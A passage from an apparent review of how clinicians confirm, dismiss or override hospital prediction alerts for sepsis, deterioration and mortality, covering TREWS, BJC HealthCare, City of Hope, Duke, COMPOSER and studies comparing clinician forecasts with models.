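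Unanswered alerts were true about as often as dismissed ones. Some clinicians may have looked at the patient, decided the alert was wrong and left it unanswered. Under the decision rule, a risk of 13 percent probably justifies a second look at the patient, but perhaps not antibiotics.

### A label built partly from clinicians' orders

Henry and colleagues classed an encounter as sepsis if the record showed signs of organ dysfunction and evidence of a suspected infection, which could include orders, within 48 hours of each other. They adjusted for other illnesses that can produce similar readings. The clinician's response to the alert can therefore affect the label. A doctor who confirms the alert will probably order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders help the patient meet the definition even if the real problem is heart failure. A doctor who dismisses it may order neither, and if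 the patient did have sepsis but nobody investigated it, the encounter counts as a correct dismissal.

*Defining Posttraumatic Sepsis for Population-Level Research*, a study of critically ill patients, describes similar weaknesses in automated labels. Hospitals differ in when they give antibiotics, which affects who meets the criteria. Organ failure from another cause can also prompt tests and precautionary treatment, so a patient without an infection can be labeled as having sepsis.

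Both kinds of error make the clinicians look better than they were, but the errors would have to be very large to explain the whole difference. If 1,000 of the confirmed sepsis cases were false labels and another 1,000 dismissed patients had unrecorded sepsis, the share with sepsis would still be 41 percent among confirmed alerts and 18 percent among dismissed ones. Both numbers would have to be about 2,500 for the shares to be equal. The clinicians very likely had some ability to tell which patients had sepsis, although the exact shares of 51 and 13 percent are less reliable than the sample size suggests.

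The definition also provides limited evidence of upward overrides. TREWS never flagged 1,772 patients who met the criteria for sepsis, 18 percent of all cases. Because the criteria rely on orders for suspected infection, clinicians were probably treating or investigating many of these patients without an alert. The published counts don't show how early they did so.

### Which true alerts clinicians dismissed

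To study mistaken dismissals, Henry and colleagues narrowed the sample to 2,463 patients with sepsis. These patients had no antibiotic order before the alert, clinicians answered the alert within three hours, and treatment with antibiotics began within 24 hours of it. Treatment lasted at least four days, or until death, discharge to hospice or transfer to another acute hospital. Clinicians dismissed 712 of these alerts, or 29 percent. In the table, a ratio above 1 means that clinicians dismissed the alert more often, after adjustment for the other factors.

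| Circumstance | Risk ratio for dismissal | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High acute severity of illness | 1.46 | 1.28–1.66 |
| Typical signs of sepsis mostly missing | 1.28 | 1.06–1.45 |
| Alert between 3pm and 11pm | 1.20 | 1.09–1.33 |
| Alert between 11pm and 7am | 1.19 | 1.07–1.36 |
| Patient over 70 | 0.69 | 0.60–0.75 |
| Clinician had answered another alert in the past 30 days | 0.66 | 0.56–0.73 |
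| Clinician worked in the emergency department | 0.47 | 0.40–0.54 |

The typical signs were a raised lactate, an abnormal white blood cell count and an abnormal temperature, and "mostly missing" means the patient had at most one of the three. Doctors have an understandable reason to doubt an alert for such a patient, but these are also the cases in which an early warning could add the most. The result for missing signs depends on the statistical adjustment, since the unadjusted ratio was 1.01. The finding for severity is more robust, with an unadjusted ratio of 1.39. Very ill patients often have several problems that could each explain a low blood pressure or a fast pulse, and Henry and colleagues suggest that these problems mask the sepsis.

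Evenings and nights differed only modestly from days, since the adjusted ratio for the day shift was also above 1, at 1.12, although its interval included 1. The researchers suspect that workload explains the difference, because emergency departments fill up through the day and a tired clinician may find dismissing an alert quicker than completing the page. But their direct measures of workload, the numbers of recent alerts and recent admissions on the unit, had no clear association with dismissal.

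The analysis covers only true alerts, so it can't show whether clinicians who dismissed fewer of them had better judgment or were just more willing to confirm any alert. Emergency clinicians dismissed true alerts half as often as ward clinicians, but they may also have confirmed more false ones. Clinicians may likewise have confirmed alerts more readily for patients over 70, whether or not those patients had sepsis. Every patient in the sample received antibiotics within a day, so a "mistaken dismissal" here means that the clinician changed their mind or a colleague disagreed. The sample leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody treated.

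The patient affected what clinicians answered much more than whether they answered an alert at all, which depended mainly on who was working and how they used the system. Among 3,775 patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order before the alert, clinicians failed to answer within three hours for 740. The patient's signs and severity made almost no difference to whether clinicians answered in time, and age made only a small difference. Emergency clinicians, and those who had recently answered another alert, were each 22 percent more likely to answer in time. The rate of timely answers was 6 percent lower when the unit had a high number of alerts.

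After adjustment, the median time to an antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when the clinician dismissed it or nobody answered. This doesn't show that confirming the alert sped up treatment, because a doctor who believes that a patient has sepsis orders antibiotics whether or not there is an alert to confirm. A separate study of TREWS linked prompt confirmation to lower mortality, but that link is hard to interpret for the same reason.

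### Mortality alerts at BJC HealthCare

Doctors disagree with mortality alerts much less often. BJC HealthCare, a hospital system based in St. Louis, uses a deep-learning model to find inpatients at high risk of death within 30 days and prompt a goals-of-care discussion. *Improving End-of-Life Care through AI-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Saleska, Moore and colleagues, 2025) describes the programme at eight hospitals from December 2020 to December 2024. A staff member at each hospital was responsible for messaging the alerts to doctors, who answered 93 percent of them. When the patient had no earlier discussion on record, 54 percent of the doctors who answered chose to hold one, 24 percent asked the palliative care team to do it, and 22 percent chose neither.

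In *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?*, a June 2026 preprint by Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues, hospitalists (the doctors who look after inpatients) disagreed with the prediction itself in 15.7 percent of 1,830 alerts. That sample is small compared with the 13,976 patients the programme identified as candidates for a discussion, so the doctors who recorded an opinion may not be typical.

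The researchers compared two ways of narrowing down the patients with a predicted risk of at least 25 percent. One kept only patients whose risk was 50 percent or more, and the other kept only those for whom the hospitalist agreed with the alert. Both were poor at distinguishing patients who died from those who survived, with an AUC of about 0.55 to 0.57.

For a yes-or-no judgment, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. An AUC of 0.56 would therefore mean that doctors agreed with the alert only 12 percentage points more often for patients who died than for patients who survived. In TREWS, clinicians confirmed true alerts 45 points more often than false ones. But the St. Louis doctors had a harder task, because they had to forecast a death up to a month away, while the TREWS clinicians had to recognize a condition that might already be present. Death, unlike a sepsis label,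 also didn't depend on which tests the doctors ordered. The St. Louis patients were all already at high risk, which made them hard to sort further, and the model's own higher threshold did no better than the doctors.

Doctors' agreement with an alert identified more of the patients who later died than the 50 percent threshold did, but it also produced more false alarms. The first result is unsurprising, because doctors who agree with 84 percent of alerts will include most of the patients who die. The researchers suggest that this may be the better trade-off here, which seems reasonable for a conversation about a patient's wishes, because having one with someone who survives usually does little harm.

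Hospitalists disagreed with the tool more often when patients were younger, less severely ill, or had certain diagnoses, such as COVID-19. Clinicians using TREWS also dismissed true alerts more often for patients aged 70 or under, but unlike the hospitalists, they did so more often for sicker patients. Severe illness offers another explanation for a sepsis alert, but it directly supports a forecast of death.

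After hospitalists agreed with an alert, their patients were much more likely to have a documented goals-of-care discussion, a palliative care referral or a change in code status (the instruction on whether to attempt resuscitation). Saleska and colleagues call agreement critical for prompting these actions, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. A doctor who already thinks that a patient is dying will both agree with the alert and arrange the discussion, and the researchers' statistical weighting can correct only for recorded differences. Persuading a sceptical doctor to click "agree" might therefore change nothing.

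Across the whole system, documented discussions rose from 1.2 percent of encounters in 2021 to 6.7 percent in 2024. The programme had also trained more than 300 clinicians and expanded palliative care staffing, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of the alerts alone. The ratio of observed to expected deaths fell by 32 percent over the same period. The alerts are unlikely to explain that fall, because they were meant to start conversations, not to prevent deaths.

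### Agreeing with the prediction and declining to act

Clinicians can agree with an alert but consider the risk mild or not act on it. *Using Electronic Health Record Mortality Data to Promote Goals-of-Care Discussions* describes a small pilot in Indiana in which researchers told hospitalists about 42 patients whom a model had flagged as at risk of death within 30 days. The patients had been transferred from other facilities between August 2021 and January 2022. The hospitalists agreed that all 42 were at risk, but they rated the risk as mild for 17, moderate for 17 and high for 8. They planned a goals-of-care discussion or a palliative care consultation for 9. The override rate would be zero if an override meant disagreeing with the alert, and 79 percent if it meant not planning the action that the alert was meant to prompt.

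The hospitalists' risk grades were more informative than their yes-or-no answers. Of the 7 patients they graded as high risk, 4 died, compared with 4 of the 17 graded as moderate risk and 1 of the 18 graded as mild risk. These counts come from the study's breakdown by outcome, which differs by one patient from its other tally. The numbers are very small, but they suggest that the doctors could distinguish levels of risk among patients whom the model had put in a single category.

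Unless the study's table contains an error, the model's score ranked the flagged patients and a historical comparison group in the wrong order. Every flagged patient scored above the cut-off of −2.19, so a higher score should mean a higher risk. Yet across the two groups, patients who died had a lower average score (−1.1) than those who survived (−0.4). The study describes this as an association between death and a greater absolute value of the score. The study excluded patients who went straight to intensive care, died within a day or had already had a goals-of-care discussion, and removing so many of the sickest people may have distorted the ranking.

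The pilot's main result is also weak. Hospitalists planned a discussion or consultation for 9 of the 42 patients with an alert and 4 of the 42 in the comparison group. The study reports a p-value below 0.001, but an ordinary comparison of the two proportions gives about 0.13, so the difference could be due to chance.

City of Hope, a cancer centre in Southern California, built an alert that could have produced much better evidence. Roberts, Rossi and Zachariah, in *Design, EHR Integration and Evaluation of Clinical Decision Support Workflows*, describe how it worked from March 2021. For the first six months it appeared when a doctor opened a flagged patient's chart, and after that when the doctor signed orders. It showed the model's estimate of the patient's risk of dying within 90 days and the six factors that contributed most to it. It then asked the doctor whether death in that period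 was very likely, likely, unclear, unlikely or very unlikely. A doctor who ordered no consultation had to give a reason. By February 2022 the alert had fired 1,031 times for 412 patients, but Roberts and colleagues didn't report the doctors' estimates. These would have been hard to interpret anyway, because the doctors saw the model's estimate before giving their own.

The results they did report concern another alert, which prompted clinical social workers to help patients complete an advance directive, a document recording what treatment they would want. The alert appeared only when a social worker opened the patient's chart. Between February and October 2021, the model flagged patients in 798 hospital encounters, and social workers opened the chart in 484 (61 percent). Of the patients whose charts they opened, 44 percent died within 90 days, compared with 38 percent of all flagged patients.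 These figures imply that about 28 percent of the 314 whose charts they did not open died within 90 days.

So the social workers had picked out the sicker patients without using the alert, because their job required them to see the most seriously ill first and colleagues referred patients to them. The missed alerts resulted from limited staff time. But about 90 of the patients they didn't reach died within 90 days, and nobody had rejected the prediction for any of them.

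Before the tool went live, haematologists also warned that unstable laboratory results in the month after a bone marrow transplant, or after an infusion of modified immune cells (CAR-T), would make the model overestimate the risk. A silent trial confirmed that the model performed worse for these patients, and City of Hope excluded them from the doctors' alert. The log therefore omits the overrides that doctors would otherwise have had to make for them.

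In some hospitals, a mortality model triggers palliative care consultations, which the patient's own team can decline. *Recognising dying*, an article from March 2026, cites one study of this approach, Palliative Connect, in which teams accepted only 57 percent of the triggered consultations, although consultations still rose by 74 percent. The refusal rate is high compared with the 16 percent of alerts that clinicians disagreed with in St. Louis, but a team can accept that a patient may die soon and still think a consultation is unnecessary or badly timed.

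### Alerts that staff mostly ignored

*Minimal Impact of Implemented Early Warning Score and Best Practice Alert* reports that nurses at two Duke University hospitals, one academic and one community, "generally ignored" an alert built into the health record. The alert fired when a patient had a high National Early Warning Score, a scale used across Britain's health service that adds up points for abnormal vital signs. It fired 175,357 times. An event such as death or transfer to intensive care followed within 12 hours of 2.2 percent of alerts at the academic hospital and 7.4 percent at the community one. The rate of deaths and intensive care transfers didn't change noticeably after the alert was introduced.

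A nurse at the academic hospital who went to the bedside for every alert would have made about 45 visits for each one that preceded an event. Ignoring the alerts was understandable given that burden, but it was indiscriminate, unlike the dismissals in TREWS. A nurse who stops looking at alerts will miss true ones at the same rate as false ones, unless she recognizes the patients with true alerts in some other way.

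*Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, a 2019 review, cites an audit of the National Early Warning Score. The clinical response was inadequate in 25.9 percent of cases, which implies that staff responded adequately in most. The audit also found that the score was miscalculated for 18.9 percent of patients, so some inadequate responses may have followed an incorrect score.

Duke has since replaced the alert. In May 2025, DIHI, Duke's institute for health innovation, started using a new deterioration model on the intermediate and stepdown units of Duke University Hospital. It pages the nurse in charge of the patient response team, not the bedside nurses, and then does not page again about that patient for six hours. By mid-April 2026 it had sent 3,966 pages about 1,437 hospital stays, and it now sends about 9 a day. The old alert fired about 480 times a day across the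 two hospitals, though on many more wards. DIHI's update reports these volumes but not how often the nurses agreed. At Duke Raleigh Hospital, where the tool started in January 2026, team leaders are now comparing the number of pages with the number of notes nurses write after them.

A 2025 pilot in Minnesota had one of the lowest response rates. *Implementation of Passive Deterioration Index Alerts in an Intermediate Care Unit* describes coloured icons, based on Epic's Deterioration Index, in the patient lists of a 30-bed unit. The charge nurse was supposed to assess each flagged patient and call for help if necessary. Charge nurses documented acknowledging the alert in 18.6 percent of cases, which would be 27 of the 145 patients with a high score.

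Patients whose alerts went unanswered had rarely gone without attention. Clinicians had typically acted about six hours before the alert appeared, in effect making an upward override, so the alert gave them no new information. In the 111 days before the icons were introduced, the corresponding gap was about eight hours, but the difference between the two periods was not statistically significant. Deaths, length of stay and transfers to intensive care didn't change significantly either, though a pilot of this size could have missed a moderate effect.

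Most of the nurses said they would have preferred alerts that interrupted them. HIT Consultant's *How RWJBarnabas & Rutgers Scaled Epic's EDI to Cut In-Hospital Mortality by 18%* (2026) also attributes the failure of many such tools to passive notifications that busy staff overlook. That explanation fits Minnesota poorly, because an interrupting alert would still have come hours after the clinicians had acted. TREWS also used a silent icon, and clinicians answered 89 percent of its alerts. Johns Hopkins had trained staff at each hospital, recruited clinicians to promote the tool and sent weekly reports on its use. These two studies cannot show how much of the gap in response came from that effort and how much from the timing or accuracy of the alerts.

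### What nurses answer in the emergency department

COMPOSER, a sepsis model at the University of California San Diego, sends its alerts to emergency nurses. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports their responses at two departments between December 2022 and April 2023. The model labels a case indeterminate when the patient's data differ too much from its training data, and it sent 235 alerts a month, fewer than two per nurse. Nurses closed 5.9 percent of the alerts without responding and chose "Will Notify MD Immediately" for about 55 percent.

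Here the nurse passes the question to a doctor, whose opinion the alert doesn't record, so this is not a confirmation in the TREWS sense. The other 39 percent or so are not all dismissals either, since one of the options was that testing or treatment for sepsis was already in progress. A nurse clearly rejects the prediction only by choosing "No Infection Suspected."

Among patients who did have sepsis, those whose nurse suspected no infection waited longer for antibiotics. For an 80-year-old man with a moderate burden of other illness, Boussina and colleagues' regression predicts 14.5 hours from triage to antibiotics if the nurse suspected no infection, and 7.7 hours if the nurse notified the doctor at once. Both estimates are imprecise. The nurse may also have seen no signs of infection because there were none yet, in which case the patient's illness explains the delay, not the nurse's answer.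 As in the TREWS analysis, the whole difference should not be attributed to the override.

*Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a 2025 review, describes a six-month pilot of Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning tool at Duke. An average of 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis and 7 were at high risk. These figures help a hospital plan its staffing, but an override rate can't be calculated from them without knowing how often clinicians disagreed with the tool.

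Triage tools could in principle provide the most complete record of overrides. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, an American evaluation from June 2026, describes a tool that estimates each arriving patient's risk of needing critical care, emergency surgery or admission. It converts these risks into a recommended urgency level from 1, the most urgant, to 5, and the nurse can choose a different level. Because the tool makes a recommendation for every patient, its records include upward overrides that an alert log would miss, such as when a nurse assigns level 2 to a patient for whom the tool recommended level 4.

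Reliable override rates from live use are still scarce. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice*, from April 2026, reports that triage software agreed with expert nurses on 76 to 92 percent of patients in Canadian and Australian studies. These figures compare two assessments, so the remaining 8 to 24 percent can't be read as an override rate. In live use, a nurse who sees the recommendation first may adopt it in cases where she would have decided otherwise on her own, and she may also change a triage level because the waiting room is full.

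### Why the rates cannot be pooled

The systems differ in who answers, what the question is and what counts as an answer.

| System | Who responds | What the record counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREWS | Doctors and advanced practice providers | Whether the patient has sepsis now | 89% answered; 62% of answers were dismissals |
| BJC HealthCare | Hospitalists | Agreement that the risk of death is high | 93% answered; 16% disagreement in a sample of 1,830 |
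| Indiana pilot | Hospitalists | Agreement that the patient is at risk | No disagreement; no plan to act for 33 of 42 |
| City of Hope, advance directives | Social workers | Opening the chart of a flagged patient | 61% opened |
| COMPOSER | Emergency nurses | Choice of response | 94% answered; 55% would notify a doctor |
| Minnesota pilot | Charge nurses | Documented acknowledgement | 19% acknowledged |

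Even the rates of stated disagreement, which look the most comparable, don't have a useful average. The simple average for TREWS, BJC HealthCare and the Indiana pilot is 26 percent. Weighting by the number of answers raises it to 59 percent, because nearly all the answers come from TREWS. Neither average describes what happens at any of these hospitals. The rate for TREWS alone ranges from 56 to 66 percent, depending on how one treats the unanswered alerts.

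Differences in the share of true alerts would distort the comparison even if every hospital asked the same question and counted the answers the same way. If clinicians everywhere confirmed 71 percent of true alerts and 25 percent of false ones, as they did in TREWS, they would dismiss 52 percent of alerts at a hospital where half were true. They would dismiss 74 percent at a hospital where only 2 percent were true, which was the share at Duke's academic hospital. Clinicians at the second hospital would appear more resistant to the software, although they judged alerts equally well.

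Logs also misrecord what people did. At City of Hope, the alert for social workers appeared before they had read a new patient's chart. To get past it, many chose "I am not the assigned CSW" (clinical social worker), which silenced the alert for seven days. The hospital later added an option to review the chart first, which silenced it for only three hours. Until then, an analyst would have mistaken this workaround for a real reason. The doctors' alert produced the opposite error during the months when it appeared as they opened the chart. Doctors accepted the consultations it suggested, but the orders often sat unsigned and disappeared when they closed the chart. In those cases, the log recorded that the doctor had followed the alert, although the patient never got the consultation.

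## Clinicians' forecasts compared with the model's

Alert logs record what clinicians decided after seeing an alert, so they can't show what the same clinicians would have predicted without it. Some researchers have therefore asked clinicians for forecasts without showing them the model's output. Verma, Pou-Prom and colleagues did this for *Developing and Validating a Prediction Model For Death or Critical Illness* (2023) on the general medicine service of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, which had no early warning system running at the time.

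On weekdays between April and August 2019, a research assistant asked attending physicians, senior residents and nurses which of their patients were likely to die or need intensive care during the stay. The researchers collected 3,374 forecasts covering 960 hospitalizations. A neural network trained on 22,361 earlier hospitalizations estimated the same patients' risk every six hours, mainly from vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers had set its alert threshold to produce about two false alarms for every true one, the most that the hospital's doctors and nurses said they would accept.

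The researchers randomly drew one clinician's forecast per hospitalization and compared it with the model's highest score in the preceding 48 hours. They repeated the draw 500 times. The table gives the median results, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

| Who rated the patient high risk | Patients | Died or went to intensive care | Approximate number of events |
|---|---|---|---|
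| Clinician and model | 11 | 60% | 7 |
| Model only | 23 | 34.8% | 8 |
| Clinician only | 54 | 26.5% | 14 |
| Neither | 872 | 3.7% | 32 |

A clinician who dismissed the model's alerts whenever she wasn't already worried would have dismissed those for the 23 patients in the second row, about a third of whom went on to die or need intensive care. Under the invented figures used earlier, a bedside check is worthwhile above a risk of 2 percent, so she should at least have gone to look. A lack of prior worry is therefore a poor reason to dismiss this model's alerts. She might find a better reason at the bedside, but the clinicians in Toronto never saw an alert that would have prompted them to check.

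The third row supports upward overrides. Clinicians were worried about these 54 patients and the model had not flagged them, yet their risk was seven times that of patients whom neither the clinicians nor the model had flagged. A nurse who is concerned about a patient with a low score should act on that concern. The result doesn't quite establish that clinicians had information the model lacked, because Verma and colleagues didn't compare patients with the same score, and these 54 may have scored just below the alert threshold.

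When the clinician and the model agreed that a patient was at high risk, they were right more often than not, so overriding such an alert would require a specific reason. Agreement that a patient was at low risk was less reassuring than it seems from the 3.7 percent event rate, because that group was so large that it contained about half of all the events. Many of the low-risk patients who had events may have become ill later, since each comparison used a forecast from a single day. When the researchers counted the model's scores from the whole stay, it flagged 60 percent of the patients who died or went to intensive care.

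### Flagging a patient when either one is worried

Verma and colleagues also tested a policy of treating a patient as high risk if either the clinician or the model did. This can't lower sensitivity, because it only adds patients to the flagged group, but it often lowers the positive predictive value. Clinicians alone flagged 65 patients, and about 32 percent of them had the event. Adding the 23 patients whom only the model flagged, 35 percent of whom had the event, brought the predictive value to 33 percent. Sensitivity rose from about 33 to 49 percent because the clinicians and the model mostly flagged different people.

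The model alone flagged 34 patients and was correct for 43 percent of them. The policy added the clinicians' 54 patients, which roughly doubled sensitivity, from 25 to 49 percent, but lowered the predictive value by about 10 percentage points. The study doesn't report how many events the model would have predicted by itself with a threshold low enough to flag 88 patients, so it isn't clear how much of the gain required the clinicians' judgment.

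The model did about as well as the clinicians when both were limited to yes-or-no forecasts. The study reports an AUC of 0.77 for the model and 0.64 for clinicians, but the model produced a continuous score, while the clinicians could only answer yes or no. If the model's output is also reduced to yes or no at its alert threshold, the counts in the table give it an AUC of about 0.61.

The model was better at predicting transfers to intensive care, and physicians were better at predicting deaths. Among patients whom only the clinician flagged, 20 percent died and 8 percent went to intensive care. Among those whom only the model flagged, 21 percent died and 20 percent went to intensive care. Clinicians could act on their own forecasts, but nobody saw the model's, so some of the clinicians' apparent false alarms may have been patients whom they treated in time. Some of the patients whom clinicians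 expected to die may also have declined intensive care.

These results come from only 61 events at one hospital. With 8 events among 23 patients, the true risk in the model-only group could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 57 percent, so the difference between 35 and 27 percent could be due to chance. Clinicians may have understood "likely" in different ways, and nobody asked them at night or on weekends, when fewer staff are working. Four of the researchers co-invented a similar warning system that a start-up acquired.

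### The older record

Long before hospitals used machine learning, researchers had found that combining a doctor's forecast with a model's could be more accurate than using either alone. Knaus, Harrell and colleagues (1995), in *The SUPPORT Prognostic Model*, studied seriously ill adults at five American academic hospitals. Their model predicted survival over 180 days from the patient's diagnosis, age, time in hospital, cancer status, neurological function and 11 physiological measurements. On the third day of the study, interviewers asked the physicians for their own estimates of survival. Among 4,028 patients, the model ranked patients by risk with an AUC of 0.78, and the physicians ranked them equally well. Combining the two sets of estimates raised the AUC to 0.82.

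That gain is modest, but it comes from far more patients than the Toronto result. It shows that physicians could add something to a model with few inputs, though perhaps less to one that uses much more of the record.

In intensive care, doctors appeared to predict mortality much better than scoring systems did. Sinuff, Adhikari and colleagues (2006), in *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit*, reviewed 12 studies of predictions from the first 24 hours after admission. In the seven studies that allowed the calculation, doctors had a pooled AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.63 for scoring systems.

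Part of this advantage may come from doctors' ability to influence the outcome. *Clinician predictions of intensive care unit mortality* found that a physician's forecast of less than a 10 percent chance of survival predicted death even after adjustment for how ill the patient was, while a nurse's forecast did not. Staff also withdrew ventilators, dialysis and drugs that support blood pressure more often after pessimistic forecasts by physicians. A doctor who expects a patient to die and recommends stopping life support will usually turn out to be right, even if the patient could have survived, so the death doesn't show whether the forecast was sound.

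Doctors also differ in how well they forecast. In *ICU physicians' and internists' survival predictions for patients evaluated for admission*, a study of 201 patients considered for intensive care, internists predicted survival with intensive care better than intensive-care physicians did (AUC 0.76 versus 0.63), perhaps because they had known the patients longer. The American Hospital Association's *Study looks at ability of physicians, nurses to predict outcomes* describes research on 303 intensive-care patients in which both doctors and nurses were more accurate when they felt confident. A hospital that asks staff why they dismissed an alert could usefully ask how sure they were, too.

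### Doctors who read the record but never see the patient

In several newer studies, clinicians read a patient's file and predict what happened. In *A comparison of machine learning models versus clinical evaluation for mortality prediction* (2021), van Doorn, Stassen and colleagues trained a model on emergency patients with sepsis in Maastricht, the Netherlands, and compared it with four internal medicine doctors on 100 other patients, using information from the first two hours of the visit. The model's sensitivity for death within 31 days was 92 percent, and the doctors' was 72 percent. Specificity was similar, at 78 percent for the model and 74 percent for the doctors.

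Of the 100 patients, 13 died, so the model's 92 percent means it correctly predicted 12 of the deaths. The study gives a 95 percent interval of 87 to 95 percent, which is far too narrow for 13 deaths. An ordinary calculation gives 64 to nearly 100 percent. The doctors worked from a simulated health record, so they could not see whether a patient was struggling to breathe or ask how she had been the day before. The study fairly compares how well doctors and software use recorded data, but it leaves out the information most likely to justify an override.

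*A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration* (López Alcaraz, López Moran and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design and added language models. Four clinicians read files on 20 intensive-care patients and predicted death during the stay, kidney dysfunction, mechanical ventilation and treatment with drugs to raise blood pressure. The clinician beat the specialised model in 2 of the 16 combinations of clinician and task, matched it in 5 and did worse in 9. GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received the clinical data but not the heart tracings, together beat it in 1 of 8 combinations, matched it in 2 and did worse in 5. Twenty patients are too few to rank the clinicians or the models, since a random sample of that size would contain about three deaths. The ventilation and blood-pressure drug tasks also involved predicting what treatment other doctors had given,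 which depends on local habits as well as on the patient's condition.

Other evidence on language models is thin. *Large Language Models in Critical Care Medicine*, a review from November 2025, describes a study of patients receiving high-flow oxygen at several hospitals. ChatGPT-4 predicted who would need a breathing tube within 48 hours with an AUC of 0.82, about as well as specialist physicians, while non-specialists reached 0.66. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026, tested language models' predictions of death in intensive care after a brain haemorrhage and found that they varied substantially with the wording of the prompt. A doctor's disagreement with a prediction may therefore only reflect how someone phrased the question. Newer models have since replaced several of those in these studies, so the scores are weak evidence of how well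 the best current models would perform.

### Forecasts from the emergency department

The largest recent comparison is *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025). Triage nurses at six Mount Sinai emergency departments in New York recorded, as they worked, whether they expected each patient to be admitted. Over two months, 574 nurses made predictions for 46,912 visits.

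| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage nurses | 81.6% | 64.8% | 52.2% |
| Model, threshold of 30% | 85.4% | 70.8% | 60.6% |

The published rates imply that about 80 percent of patients went home, so predicting that nobody would be admitted would have been about as accurate as the nurses' forecasts. Sensitivity is a fairer basis for comparison because the nurses and the model flagged similar shares of patients, about 24 and 23 percent. The model found more of the admissions with slightly fewer flags.

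Adding the nurses' predictions to the model did not help. At a threshold of 50 percent, the model was 86.7 percent accurate alone and 86.2 percent accurate with the nurses' predictions. The model's inputs already included the nurses' triage notes and the urgency level they had assigned, and therefore much of what the nurses knew. The voting rule was also unfavourable to the nurses, because it predicted admission only if more than half of the votes were for it. With one vote each, the nurse could block an admission the model predicted but could not add a patient it had missed. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict the Toronto one, where the clinicians' value came from adding such patients.

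Doctors' first impressions can be very accurate on one question and weak on another. In *Clinical Gestalt to Predict Bacterial Infection and Mortality in Emergency Department Patients*, Espejo, Nieves-Ortega and colleagues (2025) asked attending physicians in Basel to assess 444 patients with signs of infection in 2017 and 2018, after a first look and before any blood results. The physicians' rating of the likelihood of bacterial infection had an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.76 for C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation. The National Early Warning Score had an AUC of 0.65, though it measures how unstable a patient is and doesn't distinguish bacteria from viruses.

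The same physicians were much worse at predicting death. They thought 82 patients had a better than even chance of dying within 30 days, and 16 of them died. They also missed 12 of the 28 deaths among patients for whom they had made a forecast. A doctor may therefore have good grounds to dismiss a sepsis alert because the patient seems to have a viral infection, but much weaker grounds to dismiss a mortality prediction because the patient looks well enough.

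### When the clinician is answering another question

*Looking Beyond Mortality Prediction* reports a 2022 survey of 20 primary care doctors in Boston. The doctors judged which of their own patients needed a serious illness conversation, a form of goals-of-care discussion, without knowing which patients a machine-learning tool had rated at high risk of dying within a year. The researchers selected similar numbers of high-risk and low-risk patients, so the survey's percentages don't represent an ordinary practice.

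| | Tool: high risk | Tool: low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor: conversation needed | 123 | 56 |
| Doctor: not needed now | 22 | 83 |

The doctors would have turned down 22 (15 percent) of the 145 patients the tool rated high-risk, close to the rate at which hospitalists at BJC HealthCare disagreed with mortality alerts. They gave reasons for 19 of the 22. For 14, they disagreed with the prediction because the patient seemed stable or robust for their age or illness. Two patients already had palliative care, two had left the doctor's practice, and for one the doctor thought the conversation would be too hard emotionally. A model could account for palliative care or a change of doctor if someone recorded it promptly.

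The tool didn't necessarily underestimate the risk for the 56 patients in the other cell. A doctor can think that a woman with slowly worsening heart failure should talk about her wishes and still expect her to live for years. The survey didn't track which patients died, so it can't show whose forecasts were better. Judging a conversation necessary also didn't always mean that the doctors thought it was practical. They considered a conversation highly feasible for only 36 of the 123 patients for whom they and the tool agreed.

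### What clinicians notice

Some of the clinician's advantage comes from seeing the patient. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) lists changes that nurses recognise and that vital signs may not capture. For example, a patient turns paler and keeps needing a little more oxygen, takes longer to regain his blood pressure after the nurse turns him in bed, or becomes slightly less alert than he was in the morning. None would necessarily set off an alert.

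Frailty is another example. A score based on blood pressure and laboratory results may treat two 80-year-olds alike even though one walks to the shops and the other can't get out of a chair. On the Clinical Frailty Scale, a clinician rates how fit or dependent a person is. *Prognosis Prediction in Adult Intensive Care* (Liberski, Czajka and colleagues, 2026) reports that this rating adds prognostic value to the standard admission scores. Hospitals could give the model this information by having staff record the rating.

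Treatment limits matter even more. In the intensive-care study that found life support was withdrawn after pessimistic predictions, a patient's preference to limit life support was associated with a tenfold higher rate of death in the unit. A doctor who has just spoken with the family may know of such a preference before it is recorded. A model can also use information the doctor lacks. *Comparing In-Hospital Mortality Prediction by Senior Emergency Resident's Judgment and Prognostic Models*, from an Iranian emergency department, notes that the doctors knew the patient's history and could see the patient, but made their forecasts without the laboratory results that one of the scores used.

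A 2025 record review from Oxford examined how staff responded to ward patients with an early warning score of 7 or more, which signals serious danger. It compared 340 patients who stayed out of intensive care and survived with 50 who went to intensive care and died. The patients who died had received care that was rated higher, and staff had followed the escalation rules more closely for them. Almost 10 percent of the survivors still had a score of 7 or more when they went home, and about half of these had Covid-19 or a long-term heart or lung condition. The researchers concluded that staff could distinguish between patients with the same score by drawing on concerns the score didn't capture.

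That is plausible, particularly for patients whose readings are always abnormal, but the choice of patients may make staff judgment look better than it was. The comparison included patients whom staff kept out of intensive care only if they survived. It therefore omits patients who died after staff kept them on the ward, the cases that would reveal mistaken overrides.

### CONCERN: a model that reads nurses' worry

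Nurses often write down what worries them, but their colleagues seldom read it. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* describes how nurses once clipped a coloured note to the front of a paper chart or circled a worrying value in red, but electronic records have no good equivalent.

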